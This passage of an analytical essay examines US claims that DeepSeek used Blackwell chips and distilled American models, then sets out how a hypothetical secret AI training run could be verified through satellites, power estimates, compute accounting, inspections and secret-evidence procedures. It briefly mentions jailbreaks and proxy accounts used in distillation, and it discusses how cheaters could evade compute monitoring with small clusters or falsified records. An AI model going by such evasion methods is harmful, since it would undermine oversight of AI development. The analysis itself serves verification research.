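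This is independent corroboration of a kind that Powell's claims about Iraq's weapons mostly lacked. DePue used to work for OpenAI, which had accused Chinese firms of copying its models, but anyone can download the weights and repeat the calculation. The result doesn't depend on the official, The Information's sources or the honesty of anyone who wants to sell or ban chips.

The results also fit earlier accusations by American officials, who had named DeepSeek and another Chinese firm, Moonshot AI, as users of Blackwells. The group found Blackwell traces in the newest models of both. It also found them in models from MiniMax and Ant Group, while the newest readable models from five other Chinese developers still matched Hopper. Two firms picked at random from these nine would both have had the traces one time in six (4/9 × 3/8). The officials' success is mildly impressive, though less so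 because DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the most prominent firms and the most likely guesses.

The traces do not confirm everything the official said. DePue's group says they identify the chips that created the starting numbers, and that a developer could have done the training on others. The traces also do not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The weights would look the same whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia or rented ones in Malaysia, so the traces are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

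DeepSeek could plausibly have rented its chips abroad. Owen cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI processors in 2024 and 2025. Chinese firms had been getting round the export controls through data-centre companies in countries outside the ban. Wright (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the US Commerce Department did not announce rules to close this "remote access loophole" until 16 November 2026. If DeepSeek rented its chips before then, it may have broken no American law.

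### Smuggling in general and DeepSeek in particular

Other evidence makes the smuggling explanation plausible. On 21 May 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors searched twelve places and detained three people on suspicion of using forged papers to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China (Kumar and Sahu, *Where Are They Now*). In October Blackwells turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). In late November The Business Times reported a rack of them at a Chinese data centre linked to a woman suspected of spying for Beijing (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

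On that estimate, DeepSeek could easily have found enough chips. DePue's group calculated that training V4-Pro needed some 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, with a wide margin of error. At about two kilowatts each, including networking, they would draw roughly 5 megawatts, a third of one per cent of the total. But this suggests only that DeepSeek could have obtained the chips, and none of these finds was at a DeepSeek site.

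Nvidia at first called the reports far-fetched, but in October it described smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", which concedes that some took place. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a new national security team and said it was recruiting a chief compliance officer. Huang had lost and regained his post that month during a scandal over Chinese espionage, and Congress was about to question him. Nvidia now treated diversion as a serious problem, or needed to appear to, but it said nothing about DeepSeek's chips.

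By early December the official's claim had fared differently in each of its parts:

| What the official said | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwells | Strong, from the weights of both V4 models |
| It trained the model on them | Probable, though the traces date from before training |
| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | None |
| This could be an export violation | Anonymous reports of smuggling, but legal rental abroad remains possible |
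| DeepSeek would remove the signs | Its report names no chips, but the weights it published carry the traces |

The last row counts slightly against the official. DeepSeek may have removed other signs, or may not have known that anyone could recover these.

### The distillation advisory

The same official said that DeepSeek had probably also relied on distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, or uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. The developer doesn't get the stronger model's weights, but the large set of worked examples can save much of the cost of finding out how to make a model reason or write code well.

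OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, had already accused Chinese firms of distilling their models when the White House joined them on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the alleged methods, which included proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Axios called the culprits "China-backed", which goes further than the memo's phrase, because a company can be based in China without acting for its government.

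The fullest accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to CyberInsider, the agencies say that this began by late 2024 and involved millions of requests and billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy (CyberScoop). The agencies also said that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’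 copying of AI technology* (2026).

These statements need very different kinds of evidence. An American developer can observe the traffic directly, because its own servers record which account sent which request, when, and how the customer paid. Such records could establish the totals, the disguised routing and the premium subscriptions that whole teams allegedly shared. The agencies may have got much of this from the companies. If they did, the government's agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic adds no independent evidence, just as Germany's agreement about Curveball's trucks had added none. Kratsios also promised in his memo that the government would share what it knew with the developers, so a later company report could be repeating what the agencies had said.

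Connecting an account to a particular Chinese firm is harder, because proxies are meant to hide who is using them. Analysts can look for shared payment details, matching prompts and similar timing, or an intelligence service may know from its own sources. Outsiders have seen neither the companies' records nor any such intelligence. Showing what a firm did with the answers is harder still. Server logs don't record what happens to an answer after it is sent, and a developer may collect answers to compare products or test its own model. Similarities between two models are also ambiguous, because a new model can pick up the habits of American chatbots from the large amount of their text on the public web.

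The judgement that distillation is the "core" of the firms' strategy depends on how good their models would have been without it, which no log can establish. The Blackwell evidence counts slightly against that judgement, because a firm that runs thousands of advanced chips for months is doing a lot of expensive work of its own. The two American claims are compatible, since a developer can train a large model itself and then refine it with another model's answers. But a larger contribution from the chips to V4's quality would mean a smaller one from distillation.

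The advisory also disputed the low training cost that had made DeepSeek famous. DePue's group provides a partial check. Its estimation method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match shows only that DeepSeek's published figures agree with one another, and the estimate leaves out any spending on research before the final run.

The public evidence is weakest for the statement about the Chinese government. "Likely" marks it as a judgement, and "awareness" is much less than direction. Beijing follows its leading AI firms closely, so it would not be surprising if officials knew, but none of the published detail about accounts and requests shows whether they did.

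### China's replies

The Chinese embassy called the April memo's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September Mao Ning called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said that China's AI was the result of technological self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that she did not answer the allegations about particular firms or the account of how those firms routed requests, and that the firms had not publicly answered them either.

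The observation is fair, but the missing rebuttal is weak evidence of guilt. Stan wrote two days after the advisory. A foreign ministry would not normally know what a private company's engineers had asked a chatbot, and a firm can't easily refute a claim about logs it has not seen. Iran had made the same complaint about documents it could not copy. DeepSeek and the others could still say whether they had bought access to American models and what they had used it for, and an innocent firm would have some reason to do so.

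A better defence is that distillation is common practice, and the Americans concede much of it. The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique in their announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Wright (2026), in *The Nvidia Scandal Is Only Half the Story of China’s AI Workarounds*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic use it to train new versions of their own models and that it is "not technically illegal" in the United States. American developers have also trained their models on books and web pages without asking the writers, several of whom have sued. From Beijing, it can look as though Americans call learning from other people's work theft only when Chinese firms do it to American ones.

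The American answer is that OpenAI owns the models it distils, whereas the Chinese firms took a rival's work without permission and in breach of its terms. The disguises are the best evidence that the firms knew they were doing so. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese programmer who only wanted help with code would also need a disguise. Concealment is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The volume of requests is stronger evidence, if the agencies' figures are right, and so is any systematic pattern in the requests, because ordinary customers do not ask millions of questions designed to cover one ability after another.

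### Whose rules

Neither accusation alleges a treaty violation. The chip ban is American law, which the United States applies to Nvidia's products wherever they go and which China has never accepted. The limits on distillation come mainly from each developer's terms of service, and breaking them is normally a matter between the developer and its customer. CyberScoop wrote that the government was accusing the firms of "illegally" distilling American models, but it is unclear which law they would have broken.

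Iraq, North Korea and Iran all had international obligations to explain themselves, and a refusal could itself be a violation. DeepSeek has no duty to tell Washington what chips it uses, so its silence is weaker evidence than theirs was. However, American law gives the accuser options that the Security Council did not have. Prosecutors can charge a smuggler in court, where rules of evidence apply and a defence lawyer can challenge the case. The Commerce Department can tighten a rule without proving what DeepSeek did, as happened in November.

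### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing kept dealing with each other on AI despite the accusations. The advisory appeared a few weeks before a planned meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the November chip rules came out in the week Trump was due to travel to China. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and in November they reached an understanding on military decisions. Xi and President Biden had already affirmed, in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements settles who may buy which chips or learn from whose models.

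The UN Security Council also met on AI in September 2026. It had no AI treaty against which to judge either American claim, and its procedure for testing evidence had not improved since it heard Powell in 2003.

Each government can partly check whether the other is reporting accidents through an incident channel. If one government's system damages the other's networks, the victim will know whether it was warned. But if a government reports no accidents inside its own country's laboratories, the other would need spies to find out whether any had happened.

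Promises about military decisions are harder to check. Inspectors can count missile launchers in satellite images, but they cannot tell from those images whether a person or a program chose the target. Even in the command post, an inspector would have trouble telling whether an officer was weighing a machine's recommendations or simply approving every one.

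## How an AI allegation could be tested without trusting the accuser

Outsiders could check the American claim about DeepSeek's chips because the company had published its model, but a government training a model in secret would not publish it. Suppose one state accuses another of secretly training a large model on 20,000 undeclared chips at a named site, and says it cannot reveal how it knows. No government has made this accusation, but since 2024 several research groups have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check one like it.

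The accusation combines five statements, and each needs its own evidence:

| Statement | Evidence that need not come from the accuser | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a data centre | Commercial satellite images | What kind of chips it holds |
| It draws enough power for 20,000 AI chips | Substations, meters, infrared images | What the power is for |
| The chips are there | Sales records, a count on site | What they have been doing |
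| They are training a large model | Usage records, re-running a sample of the work | Work left out of the records |
| The purpose is forbidden | Code, training data, interviews | What the government intends |

Each claim in an allegation needs its own evidence. Analysts who trusted Curveball treated satellite images of real buildings as support for his story about what went on inside them.

### The rule the accused would have broken

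A secret data centre is a violation only if some agreement requires its owner to declare it, and no international agreement does. The most detailed proposal for one is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that AI much more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards such systems until researchers knew how to build them safely.

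The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

The draft also requires any computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 processors to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days to register its clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days.

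The hardware rule makes the invented accusation much easier to test. The 20,000 unregistered chips would break the agreement even if they were switched off, so the accuser would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model. Similarly, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance without deciding whether it had a bomb.

A limit on training alone would be hard to enforce, because a cluster of this size would exceed it so quickly. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and the notes to the draft assume that a cluster achieves half that rate. So 20,000 H100s would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would reach the level that needs approval in about eight minutes and the forbidden level in 14 hours. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the forbidden level, would take 58 days.

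### From outside the fence

Because the accuser has named the site, anyone who can buy satellite images can look at it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group measures data centres from public sources, using three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Older images show when the builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. If the accuser says that training began in March and the building had no roof until June, the accusation is wrong on that point.

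The power that 20,000 chips need can be calculated. An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment, and then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and losses:

- Chips alone: 20,000 × 700 W = 14 MW
- All the computing equipment: 14 MW × 1.74 = about 24 MW
- Whole site: 24 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 = about 29 to 34 MW

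Newer chips draw more power, and 20,000 Blackwells would need 40 MW or more. The accuser would therefore have to specify the chips, or it could claim that almost any power reading supported its allegation.

A real site gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment, or about 24 MW per 20,000. This confirmation is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI estimated both numbers partly with the same methods, and Google's own chips differ from Nvidia's.

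Epoch AI estimates power from images by identifying the type of cooling unit and counting the fans. It believes four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 24 MW would be consistent with anything from about 14,000 to 28,000 H100s. That is precise enough to distinguish the alleged cluster from an office block, but not to confirm the number of chips. The method can also produce much larger errors, as when Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW.

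Nearly all the electricity a computing site uses ends up as heat, so infrared images can indicate whether the site is running. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an image of a 700 MW site at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Infrared images don't show what the computers are doing, however. The computers at that site were mining cryptocurrency, so the accused could claim that its own building was doing the same, and the heat alone could not disprove this.

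Electricity meters would be more precise, but the accused state's grid company would probably hold the readings. Outsiders could check them against the size of the transformers and power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that big lines are visible from space and that the work of burying them would be visible too. They also suggest inspecting other heavy users, such as aluminium smelters, in case somebody has converted one into a data centre.

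### Following the chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and their main parts, so the chips leave a commercial trail. Chip makers know which server makers and distributors they supplied, and those firms know their customers. At the 2025 price, 20,000 H100s would have cost about $625 million.

However, sales records cannot clear the accused. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million are 225 times the 20,000 chips in the accusation. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Either group could easily include 20,000 hidden chips, so missing paperwork would be weak evidence that the chips were at this site.

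The records become much more useful once inspectors are inside the site. If the serial numbers on its chips match a shipment that a distributor sold to a trading company elsewhere, the inspectors have evidence from a firm that had no part in the accusation. They may also have found a smuggling route that the accuser did not know about.

### A visit within 24 hours

Article X of the draft treaty covers outside monitoring and inspections. It relies first on "national technical means", which it defines to include satellites, aircraft, signals collection and cyber operations. Each state may use these to check on the others, within international law. No state may interfere with another's monitoring or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. This language comes from Cold War missile treaties. Under it, covering a building's cooling units to hide them from satellites would be a violation, whatever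 was in the building.

Article X also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. The request goes to an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. If both agree, the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the agreement. No state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

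The 24-hour deadline is too long to stop a run that passes the limit in 14 hours, but short enough that the hardware would still be there. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 20,000 H100s make 2,500 servers weighing some 325 tonnes. Nobody could move them past a guarded gate unseen, whereas the trucks in Powell's photographs could have driven away long before anyone asked to see them.

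The accuser could ruin this test by making its accusation public first. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the chips are at the site, and that inspectors who arrive without warning would find them 95 per cent of the time if they were there. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the chips were there falls to 17 per cent. Now suppose the accuser publicly names the site two weeks before the inspection, giving the accused a 50 per cent chance of removing any chips in time. If the inspectors then find nothing, the probability is still 68 per cent, so the inspection would do little to clear an innocent state.

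The consensus rule is a more serious weakness. The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site, and the refusal would not count as a violation because the treaty permits it. The treaty's inspections are modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention the inspected state has no right of refusal, and the Executive Council can stop a visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Even so, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. States may be reluctant to accuse one another formally when the search might find nothing.

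Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely on their own intelligence anyway, and the draft entitles both to everything the treaty's technical staff learn. But Article XII lets any member act against a suspected superintelligence project on "credible evidence", by sabotage or even military attack as a last resort. The draft does not define "credible". The attacker must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action. A state whose inspection request had failed could therefore bomb the site on evidence that nobody else had seen. The drafters reply that states will defend themselves against such threats regardless of any treaty, and that written conditions at least make abuse harder.

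### What the chips have been doing

Suppose the inspectors find 20,000 chips, and the accused government admits that it failed to register them but says they only run a chatbot. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same chips as training. The admission establishes a violation, but other governments still need to know whether the site has produced a dangerous new model.

Operators normally keep records of the jobs their chips run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could test those records by "compute accounting". The operator declares what every chip did in every hour. The inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on a separate computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the results match, the operator can argue that its chips had too few unexplained hours for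 a forbidden run.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on how much computing the operator has to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 14 of the 720 hours in a month, or about 2 per cent. If inspectors divide the month's work into equal portions and check some at random, they need to check about 150 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false entry. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for nearly two months, so a few checks would expose it.

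This calculation assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it. But chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, and an operator could design false records to pass a partial check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by RAND researchers, treats both as open research problems.

The site's wiring would also be evidence. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering questions can work in small groups. Fast links across the whole site would show that it could train a large model, though not that it had. Wiring is more useful for preventing future violations. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside the group. The groups could still serve a chatbot,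 but they could not efficiently train a model together.

Baker and colleagues also propose devices that would record traffic between chips or measure their power use, and security features inside the chips that would log what the chips do. They expect that determined states could get round these measures until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and Thiergart make a similar assessment but add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In the invented case, inspectors could copy the logs under seal, look for saved versions of a half-trained model, and interview the technicians separately.

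### What it is for

Images and meter readings cannot establish what a government intends. Under Article II of the draft, intent does not have to be proved, because anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

This would spare inspectors arguments about a buyer's intent, like the one over the aluminium tubes. But it could treat a hospital that had trained a large medical model without permission as a threat to humanity. The treaty body could authorise such projects in advance, and the presumption might be fair to an operator who could have applied but did not. The presumption would still be a poor basis for an attack, because the same evidence would fit either a careless company or a secret weapons project.

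If governments wanted to know the purpose anyway, they would have to examine the training data and code. Scher and Thiergart also discuss testing the finished model in a sealed environment, where both sides would approve the test and neither would see the other's secrets. The results would be evidence of what the model could do and how dangerous it was, but not of why it was built.

### Violations that leave little trace

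The invented accusation is a favourable case because 20,000 chips are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate how well each method works for clusters of different sizes. The table combines their judgements on satellites with the power calculation above:

| H100s | Power for the whole site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Help from satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 146–171 MW | 3 hours | Very useful |
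| 10,000 | 15–17 MW | 28 hours | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.5–1.7 MW | 12 days | Some |
| 100 | 150–170 kW | 117 days | None |
| 16 | 23–27 kW | 2 years | None |

A cheat could therefore use 1,000 chips instead of 20,000 and wait less than two weeks. It could also spread a run over several small sites, although the run would take longer. The problem gets worse as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Partly for this reason, they would restrict research into better training methods.

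That research would be the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s draw about 12 to 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

Inspectors would have to look for people instead. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that inspectors could interview them and check where they work. He lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors at AI companies and automated reviews of their code. He points out that small experiments often mislead, so a team would need a larger, more visible test to be sure of an idea. But AI systems may soon do much of this research.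 They are easy to copy, and a project that relied on them might have no former employees for inspectors to interview.

Distillation leaves little physical trace because the copying firm needs only modest computing power. The evidence is in the American developer's logs and the Chinese firm's training data. A neutral examiner with access to both could check whether answers from the developer's model appear in the training data. But neither side has a duty to hand over its files, and a guilty firm could delete the copied answers. The developer might also resist, because its logs contain customers' private questions.

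### Four ways to use secret evidence

The accuser in the invented case says it cannot reveal its source. Courts and international bodies have tried several ways of handling such evidence, which differ in how much the accused must take on trust.

The least demanding approach is to treat the allegation only as a tip. The accuser tells inspectors where to look, and its word does not count as proof. UNMOVIC used intelligence this way in Iraq. Similarly, under Rule 70 of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a government could give the prosecutor confidential information solely to help find new evidence. The prosecutor could use the original information in court only with the government's consent and after showing it to the accused.

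An investigator who accepts a confidential tip may learn something that helps the accused and be unable to pass it on. This happened in the first case at the International Criminal Court, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The prosecution had collected some 200 relevant documents on condition of secrecy, most of them from the UN, including material that might have helped the defence. It could not show them even to the judges, who halted the case in June 2008 and let it resume only in November, after the suppliers had agreed to let the judges see the documents. An AI treaty should require an accuser who gives inspectors the address of a suspected site to also reveal what weakens its case, such as an informant's record of lying.

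Another approach is to show the evidence to a small panel with security clearance. Panel members can question the intelligence service about its sources, as the IAEA's staff did with the documents on Iran. But the panel's independence depends on how its members are chosen. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean that resembled a nuclear test. A White House panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the secret data and concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Several American intelligence specialists disagreed, and critics suspected that the finding suited an administration that did not want a crisis. Outsiders still cannot determine from the published data whether the flash was a nuclear test.

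Governments would also have to decide which institution should host an AI panel. The Security Council would be an obvious audience for its findings, but it has no structured access to technical expertise on AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The panel would need engineers who could tell whether a 30 MW reading was consistent with the claims being made, and the accused state would want a say in choosing them.

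A panel may still hear only the accuser's side, a problem that an advocate for the accused is meant to solve. Britain has used "special advocates" since 1997 in deportation cases that rest on secret intelligence. The advocate sees the evidence and challenges it in a closed hearing, but generally may not discuss the case with the accused after seeing it. The European Court of Human Rights held in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) that the accused must at least know enough to give the advocate useful instructions. In an AI case, the advocate could ask whether two reports came from one informant, or whether a cryptocurrency mine would fit the evidence as well.

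Governments must freeze the assets of people on the UN's list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda and Islamic State. For years, those people could contest their listing only through governments. In 2009 the Security Council created a related office, that of the ombudsperson, after European judges had ruled that the EU violated the rights of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, by enforcing his listing without telling him the evidence. The ombudsperson, a neutral reviewer rather than a defender, gathers information from governments, puts the case to the person, and asks whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

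Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone from the list has taken effect after 60 days, unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the full Council. Most completed cases have ended with the person coming off the list, as Kadi did in 2012. But the ombudsperson cannot force a government to reveal its intelligence. Some governments have signed agreements to share it, and others decide case by case.

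The office is a good model for an AI dispute in one respect. The committee can overrule the reviewer only if its members are unanimous. Under the draft AI treaty, an inspection cannot begin without unanimity. If inspections followed the committee's rule instead, an independent reviewer could recommend a visit, and the accused could not stop it without the accuser's agreement.

The strictest approach is to require independent corroboration before anyone acts on an allegation. War crimes courts do not generally demand it, and the International Criminal Court's rules bar its judges from making it a legal requirement. But these courts are wary of evidence that the defence could not test. Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a conviction may not rest solely or decisively on such evidence, and the Special Tribunal for Lebanon applied the same limit to anonymous witnesses.

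Corroboration of the hypothetical accusation would have to support the disputed claim. If the accused admits that the building is a data centre but denies that it trains models, another satellite image would not help. A distributor's records, a whistleblower who contacted inspectors directly, or an on-site count of the chips might help. A second government's intelligence would qualify as corroboration only if a reviewer had traced its sources.

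As with the file on Iran, the right procedure depends on what is at stake. A tip is enough to justify a visit. A panel and an advocate would suit decisions that are costly but reversible, such as suspending chip sales. Sanctions on a whole economy, and especially an attack, should not go ahead until the evidence has been corroborated and the accused has had a chance to answer it.

### Access that reveals secrets

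Inspections could also fail when the accused is innocent. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the access that reassures one government also reveals the other's secrets. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control agreements are so rare. An inspector who counts the chips at a data centre also learns how much computing power the state can mobilise. Network records would show how a company organises its training. The same data centre may serve both commercial customers and an intelligence agency.

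Daley gives the example of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the Americans three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could reassure the Americans, but the Soviet government saw them as opportunities for spying. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

He thinks AI creates a cycle that worsens the trade-off. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis does not break this cycle, because software that can detect a forbidden run from power readings can also infer a rival's research schedule from them. The accused state must also consider what future software might extract from data it hands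 over today.

A Lawfare article argues that cryptography may solve the problem, because a state can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. The program might report only that no job at the site exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a proof reveals, under stated assumptions. But a government must still decide how much remaining risk to accept. The methods also depend on the computers' owner cooperating, and the invented case concerns chips that the owner has not admitted having.

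A simpler approach is to ask only for what the accusation requires. To test a claim that 20,000 chips are undeclared, inspectors need to count them and read some serial numbers, with the screens off and a neutral engineer holding the list. They need the logs only if the accused denies training and wants to be believed. A low hardware threshold makes this kind of managed access easier, because inspectors can establish a violation without learning anything about the model. The inspection could still reveal the size of a military data centre, which may be secret unless the state has already disclosed it by registering the site.

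Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He also wants a cleared or jointly trusted panel to test the monitoring tools before governments argue about them, and to publish how often the tools fail. Opponents would then find it harder to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unworkable. He claims only that this would slow the cycle, not stop it.

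*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) offers some support for Daley from the history of nuclear agreements. Panda and McKeon write that technology has limited what inspectors could check, but that the main obstacles to robust verification have been political. Still, the 1963 talks suggest that technical progress can help. Better seismology later reduced the number of doubtful events, and by 1996 governments could agree on a complete test ban.

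### Who finds the site

All of this assumes that somebody has already named the site, and the strongest case for state-supplied intelligence is that nobody else could have done so. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW if somebody looks in the right place, but they may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing power, and it concentrates on large sites that their owners are mostly not hiding.

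Below 10 MW, the useful sources are informants, intercepted messages and payment records, which are mainly gathered by intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues considered giving the treaty body its own spies but rejected the idea as unprecedented. They also thought it unnecessary, because any state that feared a rival's superintelligence would already be looking for it.

Inspectors could track chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer this because every advanced chip passes through a few factories. If inspectors followed each new chip from the factory to a registered site, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search would still depend heavily on intelligence, because nobody has identified the owners of millions of chips. But the untracked chips would age, and fewer would still work each year.

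Whistleblowers could also provide evidence without going through a government. Hundreds of people would know about a 30 MW site, including electricians, drivers and the suppliers of its cooling equipment. The draft treaty would let them report directly to the treaty body, anonymously if they wished, and would require member states to protect them and offer them and their families asylum. Curveball's case is a warning that the prospect of asylum can encourage false testimony, so the inspectors themselves would have to question whistleblowers and check where they had worked.

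These replies reduce the need for national intelligence but don't remove it. The United States would be unlikely to report its own secret cluster, but China would have strong reason to report it, and an inspector could check a Chinese tip in the same way as an American one. The treaty body could also record how accurate each government's tips had been. If several of a government's tips led inspectors to empty buildings, the body would have grounds to give that government's later requests the lowest priority.
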